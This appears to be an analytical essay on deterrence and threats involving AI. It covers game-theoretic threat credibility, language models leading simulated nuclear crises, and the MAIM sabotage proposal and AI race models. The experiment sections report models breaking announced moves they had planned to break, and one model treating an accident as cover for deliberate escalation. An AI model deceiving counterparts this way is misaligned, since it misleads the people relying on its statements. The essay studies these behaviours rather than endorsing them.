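Threats also need much less proof than promises to cooperate. Suppose a player in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma claims to be running the blackmail program, but may intend only to defect. If the target gives in, it gets 0. If it refuses, it gets −100 when the claim is true and 1 when it is false, so it should give in if it thinks the claim has more than a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, of being true. Now suppose the player claims that it will cooperate if the target does, but may intend to defect. Cooperating gives the target 2 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while defecting gives it 1 either way, so the target should cooperate only if it thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

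Partial transparency could therefore be worse than the full transparency the theory assumes. AI systems that could read each other only a little might learn enough to fear each other's threats but not enough to rely on each other's promises. The target of a threat has some protection because the blackmailer faces nearly the same odds, so the blackmailer should give up the threat if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the target will refuse.

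## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually judge each other only by their words and past moves, without the access to each other's code that AI systems have in the theory of program games. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries with nuclear weapons and recorded how they make and respond to threats.

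In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

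In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reported a more detailed test in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games. Newer models have since superseded all three. Payne concluded that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, but the rules of his game limit how widely that conclusion applies.

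### How the game worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. One player led a country loosely based on the United States around 1960, with 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology. The other led a country loosely based on the Soviet Union, with 347 warheads and a much larger army.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. The signal could include a conditional threat. Both sides acted at the same time. Payne's appendices are inconsistent about whether a player saw the other's signal before acting or only on the next turn.

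The actions formed a 30-step ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's. It ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The game gave the models a description of each step and kept score using a hidden number for each, from −95 to 1000. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright.

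The game also included accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that player learned that the change was accidental.

### Threats, battlefield strikes and total war

Payne counted several kinds of nuclear action separately, but press reports often failed to distinguish them. The table gives the share of games in which each one occurred. The "either side" column covers all 21 games, and each model's column covers the 14 times that model played a side.

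| | Either side | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert or a test explosion (125 and above) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use, meaning strikes on military targets (450 and above) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 and above) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on cities (1000) | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

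Some of the confusion arose because 95% was also the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. The figure refers to signalling in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but Payne used it for tactical strikes in the same article.

Even the count of tactical strikes may be too high, because Payne's ladder places threats to destroy cities above actual strikes on military targets. A player who went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would have passed 450 and been counted as using tactical weapons without using any.

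Accidents also inflated the totals. They happened on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games, and they always made an action more aggressive, so a decision to move tactical weapons closer to the front could become a nuclear strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticises Payne for including these cases in his overall figures for the models' behaviour. Although nuclear strikes occurred in nearly every game, the post also points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above tactical use on at most 11% of occasions.

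Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the game raised both to an attack on cities. Payne explains this in his main text, though some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic war. He also contrasts Claude, which never went that far, with the other two models. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 may be luck, since Claude often threatened to destroy cities, and an accident of two steps would have turned that threat into the attack.

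### What opponents did next

Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions after which the opponent had at least one more turn. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those at the tactical threshold. (A table in his appendix gives the tactical figure as 14%, or four of 28 cases. If both figures refer to the same 28 cases, the difference is one case.) Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported the 25% as the response to an enemy's use of nuclear weapons, but most of the 268 actions were lesser steps such as alerts.

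Explicit threats worked about as well. Payne found 285 signals of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through on them. Claude made only 34 and followed through more consistently, but its success rate was almost the same, at 29%.

These figures are a poor measure of deterrence, because Payne counts a threat as a failure if the opponent carries on at the same level. Suppose one side threatens to retaliate if the other uses nuclear weapons, and the other continues its conventional attack without using them. The threat may have worked perfectly, but it counts as a failure. Payne's measure is closer to one of compellence, since a threat succeeds only if the opponent retreats from something it is already doing.

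He also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so after 10% of ordinary turns, a 25% rate after nuclear actions would suggest that those actions encouraged de-escalation, but if they did so after 40%, the actions probably discouraged it.

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the ladder had eight steps for doing so, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which the models chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne finds this alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

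The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A player who chose a lower step than its opponent lost territory, and a player gained nothing by calming the crisis. The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, the players read in the prompt that allies would desert them if they backed down. In another, the side with less territory after 15 turns would lose a whole mining concession.

### A nuclear war that somebody could win

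In the base game, each side loses 100 if the bomb explodes, whoever is to blame. Payne's game counted a nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. Every game had a winner, including the three with a strategic nuclear war. An all-out attack by one side gained territory, as other high levels of escalation did. The accident rule twice turned GPT-5.2's actions into attacks on cities, and Payne describes its opponent as "annihilated" both times.

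Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. A nuclear threat was therefore often closer to a warning, because the player who made it could gain by carrying it out. Opponents still had a reason not to yield, since they could keep their territory by replying with an equally high step, while a lower step would have lost them some of it.

Two of the three strategic wars, including Gemini's deliberate one, came from a scenario in which players were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side to strike first would probably survive, and that failing to strike meant certain destruction. This made deterrence harder still, because no threat can deter a player who believes that holding back means certain death. In the third war's scenario, defeat meant the end of the player's government and imprisonment or execution for its leaders.

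The models also had no way to commit themselves. A player could announce that it would retaliate, but it was free to choose again on the next turn, and it could not set up a device that its opponent's attack would trigger. Because both sides moved at once, it could not respond to an attack until the following turn. Payne's finding is therefore about threats without commitment, which we already have reason to distrust because of backward induction.

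That left the models to judge each other by reputation. Each saw its opponent's last five signals and actions, and the game kept a longer record of serious deceptions. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included nuclear threats, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time, so its signals there indicated the least it would do. Payne says its opponents failed to adapt.

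Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible more often than either rival's. In games without a deadline, though, they had learned to expect restraint from it, so they attacked. Being credible does not help a player deter attacks if others believe it will do nothing.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible. They escalated to nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 considered each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The argument has little support because there was only one game of each kind and the results were opposite.

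Brinkmanship needs a danger that both sides want to escape, and the game's accidents didn't create one. Nuclear-level actions carried a risk of accidental escalation that the players didn't control, but an accident moved only one player up the ladder, where it tended to gain ground. This may be why no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts mentioned that option. One model wrote that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

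### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. With a deadline, its median highest action rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to a level between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances in the open-ended games and in all eight deadline games. Against Claude, it lost three games without a deadline and won three with one.

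In the contest for the mining concession, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was about one point from outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

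Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 strongly prefer restraint, but that this preference gave way when defeat was otherwise certain. Another possible reason is that nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a threat of retaliation has no force on that turn, whatever the player's preferences. This argument, from backward induction, explains last-minute strikes better than early ones, and one of GPT-5.2's most extreme actions came on turn 5 of a game that could have lasted 15.

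The deadline games also had different stories from the open-ended ones, and they included the two in which defeat meant destruction. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison with a simple repeated game in which each side gains from restraint but may be tempted to strike first. Telling the models when the game would end made war more likely in that game too. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

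### The models or the game?

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, think many readers have drawn the wrong lesson. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement, so a game between language models provides evidence only about language models. Payne mostly presents his study as an investigation of "machine psychology", but he also uses it to test theories about states, and the objection applies more strongly to that use.

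Panda and Reddie were not surprised that the models escalated. Models learn from published writing, and strategists such as Schelling and Kahn published largely about threats and resolve. Far less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. A model trained on the public record may therefore learn an exaggerated idea of how leaders think. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer no experiment to test it.

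Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules matter more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and both sides used nuclear weapons.

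League and Dawson admit that this is weak evidence because they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways. Players set their own goals in the first two versions, and in every version they could write any move instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, so they propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying the two features separately.

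Two larger experiments from August 2026 are relevant to the question, though neither repeats Payne's tournament with newer models. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, short crisis scenarios with five possible responses, no opponent and no score. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in between 8% and 22%. In one version, the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers, mostly threats, by only 4.2 percentage points. High stakes alone were evidently not enough to reproduce the change that Payne saw, which fits League and Dawson's suspicion. But answering a single question is also very different from managing a crisis over many turns.

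The other experiment suggests that the choice of model also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game. The country had nuclear weapons ready, the enemy had none, and the prompt said the leadership expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate.

| Share of runs that launched (prompts in English) | Losing | Level | Already winning |
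|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

All three models had the same goal and the same rules, so the game can't explain why GPT-5.2 always launched while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only when it was losing. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games doesn't look like a general reluctance to use nuclear weapons. The possibility of retaliation may have held it back there, in which case deterrence was working in some of the games counted as failures in Payne's figures. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

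Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. When the position was level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with English prompts and 17% with Japanese ones. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt, 93% when that prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Answers also varied when the wording stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Payne's 21 games are a small sample when behaviour varies this much.

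### Whether a model takes a threat seriously

A threat can deter a model only if the model responds to it differently from an empty threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a project to build the decoy goals that Baumann proposed, gives some reason to doubt that models do this. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, and strong models often gave in to these as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to add instructions to their prompts to get responses that were useful for the experiment.

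Models also differ in how they treat announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played six kinds of game in which each player made a private plan, announced a move and then acted. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as mere talk, which gave some players higher payoffs throughout the game. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so before making the announcement. A sincere threat of retaliation might therefore stop one model and have no effect on another, and the side making the threat could not safely predict its effect from the opponent's behavior in a different game.

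## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Governments might also use deterrent threats to control AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one country came close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They think this prospect could stop countries from trying, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

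If only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons much faster than its rivals and perhaps find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no government could trust a rival with that much power. A government could use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks to stop a rival's project, or as a last resort fire missiles at its data centres.

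### A threat its maker might survive

The country close to superintelligence is the challenger, and the rival that might sabotage it is the defender. Sabotage works mainly by denial, since it makes the winning move fail. The defender can carry it out without destroying itself. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If the defender would rather sabotage the project than lose, its threat is a warning and needs no commitment device.

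Denial alone is a weak deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The risk that sabotage will lead to war adds a threat of punishment, but the country that carried out the sabotage would suffer in the war too.

We can adapt the base game to see when this works. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *k*, which returns both sides to 0. If it fails, the challenger wins and the scores are 10 and −10. There is also a probability *e* that sabotage leads to a war that costs each side 100, whether or not it has stopped the project. The challenger holds back if

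−100*e* + 10(1 − *k*)(1 − *e*) < 0,

and the defender is willing to sabotage if

−100*e* − 10(1 − *k*)(1 − *e*) > −10.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds (*k*) | Risk of war needed to deter the challenger | Highest risk of war the defender will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | anything above 0% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 3.2% |

If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the threat is usable when the risk of war is between 1% and 9.1%. At a success rate of 50% there is almost no usable range, and below about 47% there is none, because any risk that would deter the challenger would also deter the defender.

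These limits depend on how bad losing would be. If the defender thought that a rival's superintelligence would mean a loss of 50 instead of 10, it would accept a risk of war of up to 50% for sabotage that was certain to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments would accept that much risk. They point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

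They also doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, it could probably steal a finished American model, and its nuclear forces might survive any attack the new AI made possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems did AI research by themselves. Neither group of writers can show how large the lead would be, and the defender's willingness to risk war depends on its size.

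### What counts as crossing the line

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which China should decide that the United States has gone too far. Each step may look too small to justify sabotage, like the provocations that fell short of triggering Kahn's machine.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. They chose it because it might produce a sudden lead, and because the developers might lose control of the result, which would alarm even their allies. This line is clearer than "human-level AI", but a country could still avoid crossing it by automating its research gradually and keeping a few people involved.

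They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack, without saying exactly how devastating, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A recursion would also be harder to notice than a nationwide blackout, because it would take place inside a company's computers.

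Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would give rivals more time but would also forbid more of the ordinary work countries want to do.

The line is useful only if rivals can see when someone crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the MAIM paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, acknowledges. Wildeford and Delaney mention hidden data centres and projects spread over many sites. Even if a project is in plain view, outsiders may misjudge what its AI can do.

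Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope that governments will eventually check where AI chips are and inspect data centres. Their point about races is fair, but MAIM's threat still depends on detection. Suppose sabotage always succeeds once the defender notices the project, and the defender accepts a 10% risk of war, the highest it can. If it notices with probability *d*, the challenger's average payoff from going ahead is 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d*. This is negative only if *d* is above 50%, so even a defender whose sabotage never fails has to notice more than half of all attempts.

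The challenger also has to know about the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments don't yet treat a large training run as an act of war, but would certainly treat a missile strike on a data centre as one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### Who did it, and whether it would work

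Wildeford and Delaney say nuclear deterrence worked partly because of attribution, since a country has to know who attacked it to retaliate. They think AI could make attacks very hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a project rather than punish an attack, and that fear of sabotage can deter a country even if it would never learn who was responsible.

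Their answer seems right but incomplete. The saboteur needs to know whose data centre it is hitting, which is much easier than tracing a cyberattack. Anonymity may even make the threat of sabotage more credible by reducing the risk of war. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want countries to begin with mild sabotage as a signal that worse will follow. The victim has to recognise that signal, and it may mistake an anonymous attack for a technical fault or blame the wrong country.

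The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a determined country could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or protect it better. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have poor security, and that powerful countries could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

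In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more doubtful, because cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even during wars. Security will probably improve as the stakes rise, partly because AI systems can find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that wrongly suspected a data centre might start a nuclear war by firing at it. In the table's terms, *k* might stay high only if *e* rose too.

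Better algorithms and chips also reduce the amount of hardware needed to build a given system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay AI development but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise claim only that MAIM could keep the peace for some years while governments worked out a more reliable arrangement.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States refuses to give in to threats of sabotage. It would protect and conceal its AI projects and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such defences would take time and money away from research, and that a country that built them while refusing all negotiation would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. If one side committed itself to sabotage and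 the other to retaliation, they could end up in a war that neither wanted.

### Leaving permitted projects alone

MAIM also needs linkage, since a country has little reason to hold back if its rivals will sabotage its AI projects anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would be ready to act, because military cyber units need little reason to prepare attacks on data centres. Such preparation is their job even when little is at stake. But that readiness also gives a country that respects the line good reason to fear an attack, especially as covert sabotage would be hard to prove.

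The threat is more convincing if it leaves a country with something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to threaten sabotage mainly against the riskiest methods, so that a rival would switch to safer ones. This partly answers Rehman and colleagues, who assumed that holding back meant losing the whole programme. A country that gave up only the recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry, but if it refused, it might lose much of that industry in an attack. But the saboteur would have to distinguish the recursion from ordinary AI work, which brings back the problem of visibility.

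### Why a shared disaster might not stop a race

A country might also hold back because it feared its own AI. Losing control of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic for everyone, including the country that built it. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this danger would not slow a race, however great the catastrophe.

He compares the race with a nuclear standoff. A country that strikes first pays a cost *I* to act. With probability π it disarms the enemy and wins a prize *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. If waiting is safe and worth 0, striking is worthwhile only if

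*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. A country can therefore deter a first strike by making its missiles hard to destroy or by making its retaliation more damaging.

In the AI race, π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, and *D* is the harm each side suffers if it doesn't. The country that deploys first gets an average of π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The country that comes second wins nothing but suffers the same harm if the AI goes wrong, so it gets an average of −(1 − π)*D*. The difference is π*V* − *I*, which doesn't depend on *D*. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, which is about 1.1*I* at a 90% chance of success and 10*I* at a 10% chance.

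Suppose the prize is 5 and the chance of success is 90%. Deploying first is worth −6.5 on average and coming second is worth −10, so each country does better by deploying first. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the AI, which is worth 0. Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the suicide region, which here runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If *D* were ten times as large, it would run from 1.1 to 112, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without slowing either country down. The base game gave the same result when the bomb was equally likely to explode whether or not the challenger attacked.

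Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a country thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, going first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. This is more than what it loses by acting, so it should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. If both countries think they are the more careful one, both will hurry.

Sabotage would change Tan's result somewhat, because the countries in his model have no way to stop each other. If each could disable the other's project 90% of the time without any loss to itself, the prize would have to be above 11.1 instead of 1.1 to justify going first, though the size of the catastrophe would still cancel out.

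### How sure the rival is to go ahead

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy its own AI if you wait. Tan makes this assumption explicitly, because his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which countries first choose whether to race. In that model, if the danger from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of going first, both countries can hold back and neither has a reason to start racing.

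The two results are easier to compare if we let ρ be the probability that the rival deploys when you wait. If it doesn't, waiting is worth 0. Going first is then better only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

The table shows how large the prize must be when *I* is 1 and the chance of success is 90%.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait (ρ) | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
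| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

We get Tan's result if the rival is certain to deploy, and his formula for a nuclear first strike if it is certain to wait. A 10% chance that the rival will wait is enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. If the catastrophe would be enormous, even a small chance that the rival will wait could be a good reason to wait too.

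Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race. They pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models. This evidence could soon be out of date, but they also make a more durable argument that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, so ρ depends partly on the country's own actions. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the case Tan describes.

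Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the second country received a share of the prize, it would have less reason to hurry. He calculates that, with a 90% chance of success and *D* at 100, the loser would need about 48% of the prize to stop countries from deploying before their combined benefit justified the risk. He also suggests making developers post a deposit that they would lose if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, and he admits that nobody could pay this if *D* were the cost of a global catastrophe.

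### Can the leader promise restraint?

A winner powerful enough to take everything could break its promise to share. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. They aren't sure that AI will ever provide such a lead, but a rival that expected one might attack to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this distrust as something governments must accept, whereas Patell and Guest think the leading country might be able to reduce it.

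The leader may not have to remove the distrust completely. A rival should fear domination only if such a lead is possible, the United States is going to get it, and the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose the rival gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. It would then put the chance of domination at about 51%, and if a preventive war would be half as bad as domination, it should attack. But if the United States can lower the rival's estimate of the third probability to 70%, the chance of domination falls to about 45%, and the rival should wait.

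Ordinary ways of making a promise credible work badly here. Breaking a public promise would damage a government's reputation, but the damage would have to outweigh everything the government could gain from domination, and a country that dominated the world might not care what others thought of it. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't help either. An aggressive government would spend the money too, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. A government's intentions may also change after it becomes more powerful or after an election.

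Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force and training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests. Foreign governments would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without this training, and that the existing ones would not help build more dangerous successors.

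The more speculative proposals are closer to Schelling's idea of binding oneself. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. It could install a mechanism that automatically cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. This mechanism would be a kind of Doomsday Machine that harmed only its owner and was triggered by the one act the owner had promised not to commit.

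Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. An automatic mechanism would also let an enemy shut down the data centres by faking evidence of an American attack, and the more the United States had put at risk to make its promise believable, the more it would lose. A way to cancel the shutdown would protect against this trick but, as with Kahn's machine, would weaken the commitment.
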